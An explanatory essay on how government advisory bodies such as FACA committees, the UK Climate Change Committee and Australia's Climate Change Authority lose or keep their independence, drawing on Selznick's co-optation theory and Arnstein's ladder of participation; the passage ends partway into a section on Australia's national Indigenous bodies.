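# How state-convened advisory bodies lose their independence, and what preserves it

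## What advisory bodies are and what losing independence means

An advisory body is a council, committee or panel that a government sets up to give it advice, which the government remains free to reject. Ministries consult such bodies on subjects including vaccines, pesticides, climate targets, welfare and Indigenous affairs. The United States had 1,021 of them in the 2023 fiscal year under its main law on federal committees (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024, *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*). The Department of Health and Human Services had 264, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development had three. Some are called task forces, commissions, boards or working groups, and an outsider can learn very little from the name about what a body can do.

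Popular organisations, which are closely related to advisory bodies, are membership or elected bodies that a government creates to represent part of the public. Colombia's government, for example, founded a national association of peasants in the late 1960s.

The same government typically picks an advisory body's members, pays its bills, receives its advice and is responsible for the policy that the advice may criticise. This puts the body in a more awkward position than the regulators, think tanks and parliamentary committees it is easily confused with. A regulator can refuse a licence or levy a fine, and a firm that defies it breaks the law, whereas a minister can ignore an advisory body without legal consequence. A think tank also only advises, but private founders pay for it and choose its subjects, so a minister who dislikes its reports cannot sack its board. A parliamentary committee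 is made up of legislators, takes its authority from the legislature and can often summon witnesses.

Governments often convene advisory bodies because they need expertise, since few departments employ enough virologists or soil chemists of their own. Stuessy and Marchsteiner describe the purpose as an exchange of ideas among experts and affected parties, and add that a committee can provide a forum for controversial topics. Such a forum can also lend a decision legitimacy, since people accept a decision more readily if someone they trust took part in it. Governments also convene panels to delay a decision, because a minister can decline to act while experts deliberate, and to share the blame for a choice that will be unpopular whoever makes it. Outsiders can rarely tell which motive dominated, but it matters because a panel convened for delay has served its purpose before it reports, and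 its sponsor then has little reason to protect it.

### Independence on paper and in practice

Formal independence means the protections written in a body's law, charter or terms of reference. These include fixed terms for members, the right to choose subjects and report on them without a request (an own-initiative power), and a requirement that government answer advice publicly, usually by a deadline (a duty to respond). Actual independence is the body's ability in practice to give unwelcome advice and survive it.

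A body can have formal independence without actual independence, or the reverse. Members of a council with an excellent statute may hold back because they want to be reappointed. A panel that a minister can dissolve at any time may be blunt for years, because its chair is famous and a dismissal would hurt the minister more than the advice does. Formal independence is easier to check, since anyone can read the charter. Actual independence shows only when advice conflicts with policy, so nobody really knows how independent a body is if it has never told its government anything unwelcome.

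A body's formal independence depends largely on who created it. An act of the legislature creates a statutory body, and only the legislature can abolish it. A minister, a department or an executive order creates a discretionary body, and the same authority can end it. American officials use the term differently, classing a committee that the president orders as "non-discretionary" because the agency hosting it has no choice, even though the president does. In 2023, statutes required 58% of the American committees and presidential directives required 3%.

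The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, or FACA, is the fullest attempt to write general rules for such bodies. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2010) traces the law to a belief among citizens and legislators that committees duplicated one another, wasted money and met behind closed doors. The Act limits committees to giving advice and leaves final decisions to federal officials. Membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view it represents, nearly all meetings must be open, and the public must be able to inspect the records. Each committee needs a charter before it can meet. Under the U.S. Code, the charter must list the committee's duties, the agency that supports it, its yearly cost and staff time, and how often it expects to meet. According to the Center for Effective Government, a committee expires after two years unless the agency recharters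 it, though Congress can exempt it from that limit or from the whole Act.

The rules do not cover a subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee, or a group that officials assemble to hear each member's individual advice, so an agency can lawfully use either to get advice less publicly.

FACA also separates two threats to independence that arguments on the subject tend to blur. *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, the text published by GSA, which administers the law, requires legislation creating a committee to guard against improper influence "by the appointing authority or by any special interest". A toxicology panel can readily contradict ministers and still share the outlook of chemical manufacturers. It can also sincerely defend a profession's habits because its members share them. A minister who dismisses members over their industry ties may be ending the panel's dependence on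 industry or creating a different dependence, and the quickest way to find out is to look at the replacements.

The Act gives limited help here. *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements in agency procedure, notes that the Act contains no conflict-of-interest rules for members. Other federal ethics law covers members who count as special government employees. Whether the Act alone lets a private citizen sue over a breach is unsettled, and most lawsuits rely on a separate statute on administrative procedure.

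### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley

The standard account of how a public organisation and its outside partners change one another is the sociologist Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, which Congress created in 1933 to develop a poor, flood-prone river basin across seven southern states. The Authority is worth studying here because it was the convener, the organisation that brought others in, rather than an advisory body.

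The Tennessee Valley Authority needed allies because private electricity companies wanted it abolished and other federal agencies wanted parts of it. Its leaders responded with a doctrine they called "grass roots", under which the Authority would work through the valley's existing institutions. In farming, those were the land-grant colleges, state universities with agricultural schools whose extension services kept agents in the counties. The Authority developed and made fertiliser, and let the colleges run the programme for using it on farms. County agents worked with local farmers' associations to set up test-demonstration farms, where neighbours could see what the fertiliser did. By 1949, farmers' cooperatives for buying and handling it reached 115 of the valley's 125 counties. The colleges also had a sympathiser among the Authority's three directors. Harcourt Morgan had been dean of agriculture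 and then president of the University of Tennessee (Keep, 2015, *Harcourt A. Morgan's Common Mooring Concept*).

On Selznick's reading, the Authority gained three things: a delivery network it did not have to build, an answer to the charge of federal intrusion, and the goodwill of the colleges' ally, the American Farm Bureau Federation, whose support in Congress helped protect the electricity programme. In return it lost control of its farm policy. Its agricultural staff came to speak for the colleges inside the organisation. The Authority sided with the colleges against rival federal agencies, including the Farm Security Administration, which served poor tenant farmers, and it retreated from a policy of keeping wide strips of reservoir shoreline in public hands. The colleges' own appraisal, *Study of the work of the land-grant colleges in the Tennessee Valley*, compiled by Carleton Ball,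 lists advantages to both sides. This is compatible with Selznick's account, because the Authority and the colleges both benefited from the bargain, to which the tenants were not a party.

Selznick called the mechanism co-optation, in which an organisation absorbs outsiders into its leadership or policy-making "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence" (quoted in Betz, 1964, *Philip Selznick*). He divided co-optation into two kinds.

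In formal co-optation, an organization shares the appearance of power because it needs to look legitimate or to make its administration accessible to the public it deals with. Selznick's example was the farmers' associations, whose members took on work and responsibility while the county agents and the Authority kept making the real decisions. In informal co-optation, an organization responds to pressure from people who already hold power and could do damage by sharing actual power with them, usually without announcing it. Selznick's example of this was the colleges.

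Under formal co-optation the outsiders lose, because they lend their names and get little back, while under informal co-optation the convening organisation gives up some of its freedom. Most people who complain that a government has "co-opted" its advisers mean only the formal kind, a council of prominent people with no influence. A committee that an industry dominates, and that the ministry is afraid to oppose, is much closer to the informal kind, as with the colleges. Later writers have also given the term a more negative meaning. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021), a chapter that builds on Selznick, treats co-optation as a pernicious method by which leaders invite others to share power while trying to leave its distribution unchanged. Selznick's definition does not require bad faith, and it can apply to an official who just wants the fertiliser delivered.

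One case study from the 1940s is weak evidence for a general law, but there is some support from outside the valley. *Desperately Seeking Selznick* used performance data from 500 organisations over five years to argue that outside partners can lead a public organisation to favour its better-off clients. This supports the informal half of the theory but does not address whether powerless councils pacify their members.

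The main challenge to Selznick's account concerns causes. In *Power Plays* (1997), Colignon re-examined the Authority's early history and found a series of fights. According to Rachel Parker-Gwin's 1998 review of the book, the founding act was ambiguous because Congress had not settled a dispute between social planners, who wanted a strong state and central planning, and antimonopolists, who wanted competition and decentralisation. The dispute moved onto the Authority's board. Arthur Morgan, a planner (and no relation of Harcourt), wanted to develop the whole basin for social ends, while David Lilienthal, an antimonopolist, wanted cheap public electricity. Lilienthal had better allies in Congress and a helpful Supreme Court ruling, and President Roosevelt removed Morgan. On this account, the outcome was not inevitable. Colignon complained that Selznick's version has "smooth seamless adaptations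 of seemingly peopleless organizations". Betz had noted a similar complaint in 1964, when he wrote that many critics accused Selznick of treating the organisation as a thing with a character of its own.

Most of Selznick's account probably survives Colignon's reanalysis. As Parker-Gwin reports it, the reanalysis attacks his explanation of why the Authority developed as it did, and the bargain with the colleges could have been exactly as he described even if it came out of a fight. Other historians have continued to use his work, and Hargrove's *Prisoners of Myth* builds a history of the Authority's first six decades on Selznick's book. But the reanalysis changes where to look for responsibility. Selznick's account implies that organisations under pressure drift into these arrangements. If Colignon is right that particular people win them, someone studying a weakened council should ask who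 wanted it weakened and who failed to stop them.

The bargain also had limits, because the Authority shared power only over matters less important to it. Asterisk's *The First Prophet of Abundance* (2025) points out that the Authority built its dams with its own staff, under its own chain of command, and used local partners for secondary goals such as parks and libraries. The essay argues that Lilienthal told a story about decentralisation largely to keep the Authority out of the hands of cabinet departments. Any advisory arrangement can be tested the same way, by checking whether the advisers have any part in the decisions the government cares about most.

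### How a body loses independence without closing

Abolition is the visible way to end a body's independence. Governments have several others that leave the body standing, at least in name.

Reclassification changes a body's official category and therefore the rules that protect it. In 2012 the British government abolished its Advisory Committee on Hazardous Substances, whose legal basis was a 1990 act, and replaced it with an expert committee under the environment department with nearly the same name and much the same work. A minister could abolish the new committee without going through Parliament.

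Defunding leaves a body in existence but removes the money or staff it needs to work. Congress stopped funding ACUS in 1995 without repealing its statute. The conference existed only in law until it resumed work in 2010, which would have been harder if Congress had also repealed the statute.

Redirection changes what a body works on or whom it answers to, without abolishing it. In 2016 the British Parliament removed child poverty from the remit of the Social Mobility and Child Poverty Commission and renamed the body the Social Mobility Commission.

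Governments often also control who sits on a body and when its reports are published. Changing the members is the fastest method, since a minister who can dismiss them can change the body's advice without changing its charter, as the US health secretary showed in 2025 by replacing the entire federal vaccine committee. Controlling publication is less visible. If a department must approve a report before release, it can hold the report until after the decision is made, so nobody has to reject the advice.

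### Telling a loss from an ordinary reform

Some committees should close because they have finished their task, the question they addressed no longer matters, or other panels are doing the same work. American rules allow for this. According to Stuessy and Marchsteiner, an agency that wants to set up or renew a discretionary committee must first explain why the committee needs to exist, why it is essential to the agency's business, and why nobody else could do the job. Where committees expire by default, a lapse is weak evidence that a committee has lost its independence.

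An advisory body's independence is lost if, after a change, no one with similar access and protection can still give the government the same unwelcome advice in public, whatever the minister intended. If someone still can, the change is most naturally read as a reform, even if the minister was glad of it. This is a better test than motive, because governments tend to call the closure of a troublesome council a reform whether or not it is one. In doubtful cases, a change looks worse if it closely follows a critical report, and better if the government applied one published standard to many bodies at once.

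On this test the hazardous substances case looks mostly like reform, because it came out of a review of about 900 public bodies and the work continued. The new committee did have less formal protection than the old one. ACUS could no longer advise on anything, which is a real loss even if Congress mainly wanted to save money. The poverty commission is the hardest to classify. The act that took away its subject also repealed the child poverty income targets it had been monitoring, so its task had arguably lapsed, but the commission had already warned that the government would miss those targets.

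## Deciding how far a body should stand from government

The poverty commission lost its subject while it was checking ministers' progress towards a target, which is a different job from helping them reach it. Anyone founding an advisory body has to choose between such jobs first, because the choice determines how far the body should stand from government. Its legal form, appointments and budget should follow from that. People have argued for almost every distance, and most of their arguments are stronger than their opponents admit.

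### Accountability and the case for control

Voters can remove a minister but not a committee of experts. Francis Maude, then the British Cabinet Office minister, relied on this point in October 2010 when he announced the results of the review that led to the hazardous substances committee's replacement. In his statement, recorded in Hansard's *Public Bodies Reform* (2010), he argued that the public expects ministers to answer for what government does, and that elected politicians had used unelected bodies to avoid difficult decisions. A body could stay at arm's length if it performed a technical function, needed political impartiality, or had to establish facts independently. A Labour government took a similar line in April 2025, when it began a review of every quango, the British nickname for a public body at arm's length from ministers. The minister Pat McFadden said in the Cabinet Office's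 *Hundreds of quangos to be examined for potential closure* that elected people should take decisions of national importance.

According to Lewis (2009), the American political scientist Terry Moe argued that presidents answer for the performance of the whole government, so they want staff who respond to their political needs, and he doubted that career officials would. Lewis (2005) contrasts this with Hugh Heclo's argument that the Nixon administration's attempts to politicise the budget office made it less impartial and threatened its institutional memory, which, if correct, means that political control can hurt the president who seeks it.

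Hewson (2021), in *Hot Air*, a paper for the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, applied the accountability argument to the UK's Climate Change Committee, which advises on carbon budgets (legal limits on emissions over successive periods) and reports publicly on progress towards them. Hewson drew on the political scientist Giandomenico Majone's view that independent experts may pursue the welfare of society as a whole, but only elected politicians may take from one group to give to another. Climate policy redistributes a good deal, both between generations and through energy prices. She also raised allegations of conflicts of interest among the members, and complained that the committee had become a pressure group with a media profile Parliament never envisaged. The committee had refused to release the calculations behind its 2019 estimate that reaching net zero emissions would cost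 1–2% of GDP. A tribunal eventually ordered it to disclose them, after the target had become law.

The complaint about the calculations is fair, but it is an argument for making advisers publish their workings, and a department could have withheld the same figures. The objection about redistribution is harder to answer. Hewson acknowledged that the committee only advises and ministers decide, but argued that this is a weak safeguard if everyone expects ministers to adopt the advice without much scrutiny.

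In practice, moving work under ministers does not reliably make it more accountable. *When should public bodies exist?* (Gill and Dalton, 2023), an Institute for Government paper, reviewed what happened after Maude's reforms. The National Audit Office warned that functions moved into departments could become less transparent, for instance if nobody went on publishing their accounts and performance indicators. In 2014 it found no quantifiable evidence that the changes had improved services, trust or participation. Academic researchers found that the Border Force took less notice of parliamentary committees' recommendations once it belonged to the Home Office. The Border Force is an operational service, so it is only loosely comparable to an advisory council, but the finding is discouraging if the purpose of control is accountability to Parliament. In March 2026 a minister nonetheless confirmed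 that the British government still treats new arm's-length bodies as a last resort, according to Parallel Parliament's *Arms Length Bodies* (2026).

### Advice that its recipient can punish

The case for distance starts from how leaders get information. *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) describes information rising through a bureaucracy past a series of officials, each of whom can delete some of it and few of whom have anything to add. The person at the top then chooses among options that subordinates prepared. To hear a candid reaction, that person must ask people secure enough not to care much how their advice is received. An adviser whom a minister can punish is likely to repeat the minister's own opinion.

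Their best example is pesticides. When Rachel Carson warned in *Silent Spring* (1962) that DDT was building up in animals and people, her critics pointed to reassuring reports from committees of the National Academy of Sciences. The committee on wildlife gave two pages to losses from agricultural pest control, when farmers were using an estimated 3 billion pounds of pesticide preparations a year. Its rules required unanimity, and several members had close ties to the Agriculture Department and the manufacturers. President Kennedy's Science Advisory Committee then set up a panel of nine, mostly from universities, which heard officials, company scientists and Carson over eight months. The panel recommended that the government aim to eliminate persistent toxic pesticides and criticised the government's eradication campaigns. Kennedy released the report in May 1963 and said he had already asked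 the agencies to act on it.

This is a success for independent advisers, but it doesn't fit well with measuring independence by distance from government. The Academy's committees stood further from the White House than the president's panel did, and they gave blander advice. It seems to have mattered more that most of the panel's members had careers elsewhere and owed nothing to the Agriculture Department or the chemical companies. The panel's power was also limited. While it was still sitting, the department sprayed Norfolk, Virginia, with a persistent pesticide despite the panel's vigorous objections.

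Primack and von Hippel also cite Anne Cahn's work on the American dispute over antiballistic missiles. With very few exceptions, presidential science advisers supported deployment only if they also advised the Defense Department, and Pentagon advisers opposed it only if they also advised the president. Fear of punishment could produce this pattern, but so could selection, and Primack and von Hippel note that officials tend to pick scientists who share their politics. If selection is the cause, protecting advisers after they are appointed would come too late to prevent the pattern.

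Evidence from Norway also suggests that much of an advisory body's distance from government is settled before its first meeting. *Political and administrative control of expert groups* (Hesstvedt and Christensen, 2021) draws on interviews with 26 civil servants and academics and an analysis of more than 400 temporary advisory commissions active between 1990 and 2017. Politicians exerted control mainly at the start, by narrowing a commission's terms of reference or choosing experts on partisan grounds, and very rarely interfered once work had begun. Civil servants exerted control at both stages, often by supplying the commission's secretariat. Hesstvedt and Christensen had expected politicians to hold back, because governments consult outside experts partly to borrow their credibility, and open meddling would destroy it. Academics who have jobs to return to can also blow the whistle on interference.

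Another argument for distance is that it could make policy more stable. A wind farm or a nuclear plant may take decades to pay for itself, and investors will hesitate if they expect the next government to reverse the policy. Long-term targets with an independent adviser are supposed to reassure them. Hewson doubted that they do, since the government appoints and funds the Climate Change Committee and Parliament can amend the act that established it. The objection is reasonable, but it could equally be a reason to give the committee more independence.

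### Influence from inside

Peter Gluckman, then chief science adviser to New Zealand's prime minister, argued from experience for staying close to government. In *The role of evidence and expertise in policy-making* (Gluckman 2018), he explained that he could talk to the prime minister or other ministers on any day, and so could see what was politically possible. Trust also allowed him to suggest a report or tell a minister that there was a problem with the thinking. In his view, academies of science, by contrast, produce too many reports that nobody reads, because they rarely check beforehand whether the government wants the question answered.

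Gluckman conceded that an inside adviser is less independent than an academy but argued that governments need both. His rules, which Curry (2014) reproduces, include protecting advice from political interference and delivering it uncensored to the head of government or of the relevant department. He was describing a close adviser with a good deal of protection, but many ministers would keep an adviser close without providing that protection.

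When a body advises from inside government, outsiders cannot check its influence. An adviser who changed a minister's mind in private leaves much the same public record as one who simply agreed for four years. Checking questions with government beforehand is also risky, because the questions it least wants answered may be the ones that most need asking.

The Climate Change Committee offers the most evidence on whether governments ignore distant bodies. Dudley, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies*, examined the British government's written responses to 592 recommendations from the committee's progress reports between 2009 and 2020. The government accepted 23% of them, and only 2% in full. Among recommendations for cutting emissions, it was over four times more likely to accept those that crossed several sectors than those about one sector.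 Among recommendations for adapting to a warmer climate, it was nearly five times more likely to accept repeated ones than new ones. According to the Tyndall Centre's *How to boost the policy impact of climate advisory bodies*, accepted recommendations also tended to be short and to specify one action for a named recipient.

There is no way to tell whether 23 per cent is low, because nobody has a list of what close advisers suggested in private and how often ministers agreed. Written acceptance is also a rough measure of influence, since a government can accept a recommendation and do nothing, or decline it and adopt it two years later. And the figure leaves out the committee's most important advice, on the size of the emissions limits, which even Hewson says governments have generally followed.

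The committee also informs Parliament. *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova et al., 2021) found that members of all parties cited its analysis, often to demand more ambition, and found little evidence that it merely justified decisions the government had already made. The opposition could not use the committee's advice this way if the government received it in private.

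More than 40 countries have climate advisory bodies. Early studies suggest that these bodies have the most impact when they are independent, small and well resourced, with members chosen for expertise, but ScienceBrief's *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy responses* notes that there is little evidence on whether governments take up their advice. A body's design may matter more than its distance from government. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Climate Policy Councils* (2021), a council's influence depends strongly on whether the government has a legal duty to respond to its advice. The claim that independence reduces a body's influence is therefore unproven, and independence seems more likely to change how the body exerts influence.

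### Can experts keep to the science?

Making experts fully independent on matters of fact and leaving every value judgement to ministers is an appealing compromise, but it is hard to apply because somebody has to decide which is which. The sociologist of science Sheila Jasanoff studied American regulatory advisers in her book *The Fifth Branch*. Her *Expertise and Regulatory Science* argues that advisers and officials create the boundary between science and policy in the course of giving and taking advice. This means nobody can fix it beforehand. Calling a question "scientific" hands it to the scientists, so scientists, officials and interest groups all have a reason to draw the boundary where it suits them. Jasanoff found all three groups doing so.

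When a pesticide has worrying animal tests and no human data, whether the evidence justifies restricting it depends partly on how bad it would be to restrict a safe pesticide or allow a harmful one. That is a value judgement, and a toxicologist can hardly avoid making it. Gluckman's answer was to set out the options and their consequences without recommending any. This helps, but the adviser still chooses which options to list. A founder can write "scientific advice only" into a charter, but should expect ministers to invoke the phrase whenever the advice is unwelcome.

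### Participation without power

All of this concerns experts. Governments also invite ordinary people to advise them, and the sharpest criticism of that practice is Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme to rebuild poor urban neighbourhoods, in 1967 and 1968, as Gaber recounts. She defined participation as a redistribution of power to people who lack it, and ranked eight arrangements by how much power they transfer:

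| Rungs, from the bottom | Arnstein's grouping | What citizens can do |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, therapy | Non-participation | Listen while officials "educate" or "cure" them |
| Informing, consultation, placation | Tokenism | Hear, speak and advise, while officials decide |
| Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Citizen power | Negotiate, hold a majority, or run the programme |

Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation places advisory committees on two rungs. Urban renewal committees were on the bottom rung, manipulation, because officials used the meetings to persuade citizens and the committees were mostly names on a letterhead. Model Cities committees reached placation, where residents could advise endlessly but officials judged whether the advice was feasible. A body whose advice government is free to reject can rise no higher than placation, however well its founders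 design it.

In Providence, Rhode Island, residents of a neighbourhood that was half black and half white discussed a plan for six small playgrounds, four of them in the white district. When black representatives objected, a city official gave a long technical answer about costs per square foot. Most residents did not understand it, and they endorsed the plan unchanged, which gave the city evidence that they had participated.

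Residents gained significant power in only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities, and in all but one of those they got it by making angry demands. In Philadelphia they threatened to protest against the city's funding application, then rewrote the application's section on participation, and the city adopted their version word for word. Their organisation won five of eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, which paid for its own planners and organisers. Arnstein thought partnerships worked best when leaders answered to an organised community, had money to pay themselves, and could hire and fire their own technical staff.

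In *Poor People's Movements* (1977), Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued, more pessimistically, that poor people win concessions through disruption and that building permanent membership organisations draws energy away from it. Officials deal with such organisations while unrest lasts and lose interest when it fades. Arnstein's fifteen cities fit the claim that disruption wins concessions. But she expected an organised base to keep what protest had won, while Piven and Cloward thought it would become unable to win anything more.

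Arnstein concludes that advice falls short partly because she defines participation as power. Her own article contains a counterexample, in which residents who were only consulted changed a plan. Planners in Denver assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers were overcharging them. After the residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave them credit and cashed their cheques, the programme switched to setting up credit institutions. The planners lacked information and wanted it, so they were much easier to influence than officials who have already made up their minds.

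### Adviser, watchdog or representative

*Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash and colleagues, 2003) argued that efforts to connect knowledge with action succeed more often when they are salient (relevant to the decision), credible (technically sound) and legitimate (fair to the people affected). These qualities are hard to maximise together. Daily contact with a minister helps keep advice relevant but can damage its credibility, and adding every affected group to a panel may improve legitimacy but make it harder to agree on technical questions. A founder can choose a body's distance from government more sensibly after deciding which of three roles it will play.

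An adviser helps a government reach goals it has chosen. The accountability argument is strongest here, and ministers can reasonably pick someone they trust and talk in private. An adviser needs only modest protection: a livelihood that does not depend on the minister, and direct access to whoever decides, so that officials cannot soften the message.

A watchdog reports to the legislature and the public on how the government is doing. Because the government would otherwise control it, it needs much more protection: a legal basis that ministers cannot revoke, fixed terms, a secure budget, the power to start its own inquiries, and the right to publish without permission. The government will probably confide in it less as a result, but its independence is worth that loss. Even the British review of 2025, which put the burden of proof on quangos, exempted those whose job is to scrutinise government.

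A representative needs more than insulation from ministers. The people it speaks for must be able to choose and remove it, and it needs money and staff that the government does not control, or it will end up on the lower rungs of Arnstein's ladder. Governments also seem readier to do without this role than any other. Under the same British review, the need to engage stakeholders did not justify a body's existence. *Expertisation or Greater Representation?* (Christensen and Hesstvedt, 2018) found that academics' share of seats on Norwegian advisory commissions rose markedly between 1972 and 2016, while interest groups' share held steady or fell.

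Real bodies mix the roles. *Balancing Expertise, Societal Input and Political Control* (Van Damme, Brans and Fobé, 2011) compares European education councils, which are supposed to supply both expertise and the backing of interested groups. The Climate Change Committee proposes carbon budgets as an adviser and also acts as a watchdog by reporting when ministers are missing them. The 2008 act gave it both roles, though Hewson saw the second as a drift from the first. A founder who wants one body to do both jobs should give it a watchdog's protections, because otherwise a minister angered by a progress report can retaliate against the adviser.

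## Choosing the legal basis

A watchdog needs a legal basis that ministers cannot revoke, but passing an act of the legislature takes time and votes, so many founders settle for a weaker basis. The four usual choices differ in who can abolish the body, how long that takes, and how much trouble abolishing it causes the government.

| Legal basis | Who can end the body | How fast | Political cost |
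|---|---|---|---|
| Ministerial decision | The minister who made it, or a successor | Within a day | Usually a few days of criticism |
| Executive order or charter | The president, or the agency that holds the charter | Within a day, or by letting the charter expire | Still low, though the closure appears in a public register |
| Statute | A majority in the legislature | Months or years | A public debate and a recorded vote, which the government may lose |
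| Constitution | Whoever can amend it, which in Australia means the voters | Years | A national campaign |

A weak legal basis has some advantages. Governments need a panel on an epidemic sooner than a legislature can pass a bill, and ministers are probably more willing to set up bodies that they can close. Statutes also keep some bodies in existence after they are no longer needed. A statute can also protect a body less than it appears to, because a legislature can delegate its power of abolition to ministers. The British Parliament did this in the Public Bodies Act 2011, which let ministers close a long list of statutory bodies by order, with far less debate than a separate bill for each would have needed. Ministers used the Act to abolish the hazardous substances committee.

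### Two climate bodies and one election

Australia's change of government in September 2013 allows an unusually clean comparison between a body that a minister could close and one that only Parliament could. The outgoing Labor government had set up both. The Climate Commission, a discretionary body, explained climate change to the public, publishing 27 reports and holding forums around the country in two years. The Climate Change Authority, a statutory body modelled on Britain's Climate Change Committee, advised on emissions limits and reviewed climate laws. Tony Abbott's conservative Coalition had said before winning the election that it would close the Commission and other climate institutions.

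The new government closed the Commission on its second day in office. The environment minister, Greg Hunt, phoned the chief commissioner, Tim Flannery, that morning to tell him, according to Eco-Business' *Abbott shuts down Climate Commission*. Flannery said Hunt gave no reason during the call. In a public statement, Hunt said the closure would avoid duplication and save A$580,000 that year and up to A$1.6 million a year afterwards, and that the environment department would continue to provide independent advice. It is hard to see how a department could give independent advice on the policy of the minister it answers to. The commissioners soon regrouped as the privately funded Climate Council.

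Hunt had also approved the drafting of a bill to abolish the Authority. According to *Bills Digest no. 25 2013–14* (Talberg and Loynes, 2013), a briefing by Australia's parliamentary library, the government argued that the Authority existed mainly to serve the carbon price. Since the government was repealing the carbon price, it saw no value in keeping the Authority, and it expected abolition to save A$22.2 million over four years.

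This argument was reasonable for part of the Authority's work, since nobody needs advice on the level of emissions caps once the caps have gone. But the Authority also reviewed the renewable energy target, a carbon credit scheme for farmers and the national system for reporting emissions, all of which were going to continue. The bill gave those reviews to the minister. It also deleted the provisions that allowed a review to include recommendations and required the government to answer them in Parliament within six months.

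A Coalition senator had suggested in 2011 that the national science agency and the Productivity Commission, a government economic research body, could together do the Authority's reviews. Talberg and Loynes pointed out that, under the science agency's charter, staff were not to debate the merits of government policy. They also cited a 2012 survey in which Australians ranked university scientists first for trust on climate change information, government scientists sixth, and the government itself eleventh, alongside car and oil companies.

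On 3 March 2014, the Senate rejected the bill to abolish the Climate Change Authority, according to Parliament of Australia's *Bills discharged from the Senate Notice Paper*. Regfollower puts the vote at 38 to 32. The government tried again in June with a second bill. The lower house passed it in three days and the Senate debated it on 10 July, but it remained there until it lapsed in April 2016, according to Parliament of Australia's *Climate Change Authority (Abolition) Bill 2013 [No. 2]*.

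Clive Hamilton, an ethicist who sat on the Authority, explained the stalemate in The Conversation's *Ignored by the government, shrunk by resignations*. The government needed the votes of a small party led by the mining businessman Clive Palmer. Palmer agreed to repeal the carbon price but not to abolish the Authority, and he persuaded the government to extend the Authority's funding and have it study emissions trading.

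So the statute protected the Authority, but only because the government lacked a Senate majority and one party leader wanted something for the Authority to do. With a few more Senate seats, the Coalition would probably have closed it in 2014. The Commission's supporters never had the chance to bargain, because Hunt did not need anyone's vote to close it.

### What the statute left exposed

The Authority continued to exist in law but lost most of its capacity. Its staff fell from a peak of 36 to 20 by June 2014, according to the Climate Change Authority's *Annual Report 2013–14* (2014), though in the same report its chair, Bernie Fraser, a former governor of the central bank, put the number at a dozen. The government did not have to dismiss staff or pass the abolition law to bring this about. It repeatedly announced that it would abolish the Authority, which expected Parliament to do so and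 therefore planned for its closure and helped its staff find other jobs.

Four of the nine members resigned between March and September 2014, and the government did not replace them for more than a year. Hamilton conceded that this had a logic, since ministers had said they had no confidence in the Authority and could hardly be expected to spend money on new members. Fraser resigned in September 2015, according to the Climate Change Authority's *Annual Report 2014–15*. The following month the government, under a new prime minister, appointed a chair and four members. Four seats were empty again in the Authority's *Annual Report 2016–17* (2017), which also lists nine staff and records that government policy was still to wind the Authority up. The chief executive's job had been vacant since April 2015, according to a Parliament of Australia list of vacancies, and a series of temporary appointments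 covered it.

The Authority's act created the posts, but this did not make the minister fill them or keep the staff from leaving.

In February 2014 the Authority recommended that Australia cut its emissions by at least 15% from 2000 levels by 2020, when the government's minimum commitment was 5%. Ministers had a legal duty to respond formally. But that duty was in the carbon price law, not the Authority's own act, so it lapsed when Parliament repealed the carbon price, and the government never had to respond. A founder should therefore check which act contains each protection, because a government can remove any that are in other laws without changing the body's own statute.

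The Authority's own act did protect the content of its work. The minister could give it general directions but could not tell it how to conduct a review or what to conclude, and the Authority could research subjects it chose itself. It published four extra papers in 2013–14, the year its staff were leaving. In 2015 Abbott had a committee in his own department advise on Australia's target for the Paris climate summit, but the Authority still repeated its own earlier advice. Hamilton, a member of the Authority, thought its targets had become the benchmark for judging the government's. He was assessing his own work, but his view seems plausible.

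Such a power is of limited use to a body with nine employees. In 2017 the government asked the Authority to help write an unplanned report on energy policy in about seven weeks. The Authority met the deadline by moving staff off the land-use study it had chosen itself.

The Coalition's most contentious appointment was Grant King, a former gas company executive, whom it made chair in 2021. *What's next for the Climate Change Authority* (2022), from the Australia Institute, a progressive think tank, argued that the Coalition had distorted the Authority's role after failing to abolish it, and pointed to King's posts in carbon offset and renewable energy companies. King replied that members disclosed their interests and that anyone could judge the published analysis. The article alleged no impropriety and identified no advice that the appointments had changed, so it is unproven that they biased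 the Authority's conclusions.

Labor returned to power in 2022 and revived the Authority. The Climate Change Act 2022 gave it a legal role in advising on national targets and yearly progress. A minister who rejects this advice must now explain why to Parliament in writing, according to The Conversation's *What’s next for the Climate Change Authority under Matt Kean’s leadership?* The same article reports new funding of A$42.6 million over four years and a staff of 65 in June 2024. The Authority's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) shows that by mid-2025 every seat was filled and the Authority had published three reports within a year on subjects it chose itself. In August 2026 a new chief executive signed the Authority's *Corporate Plan 2026-27* (2026) under the same 2011 act that the Coalition had twice tried to repeal.

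As with the Administrative Conference of the United States, this recovery was easier because the act had survived. Labor had to supply money, members and new duties, but it did not have to create a new body. The revival is weaker evidence of whether the Authority is independent now, because it is advising a government that mostly wants its advice. Ministers agreed, at least in principle, with seven of its ten recommendations in 2024 and accepted its proposed emissions target for 2035. Its independence will face a harder test when a government dislikes its advice and has the votes to act against it.

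### Australia's national Indigenous bodies

Australia has tried nearly every legal form for a body to represent Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people nationally. The bodies were popular organisations, so they could claim to speak for a public, which the Authority could not, and their conflicts with government were as much about power as about advice. The fullest short history is *Former Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Australian Government representative and advisory bodies*, another parliamentary library paper, by Haughton and Richards.

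Elections came after a conference of appointed councillors embarrassed the government. In 1972 the government appointed 66 Indigenous councillors to a national conference, expecting their views to be more acceptable than those of the activists who had set up the Aboriginal Tent Embassy, a protest camp outside Parliament. The councillors gave the activists voting rights and passed resolutions calling for land rights, reserved seats in Parliament and the return of the camp. The conference does not seem to have met again.

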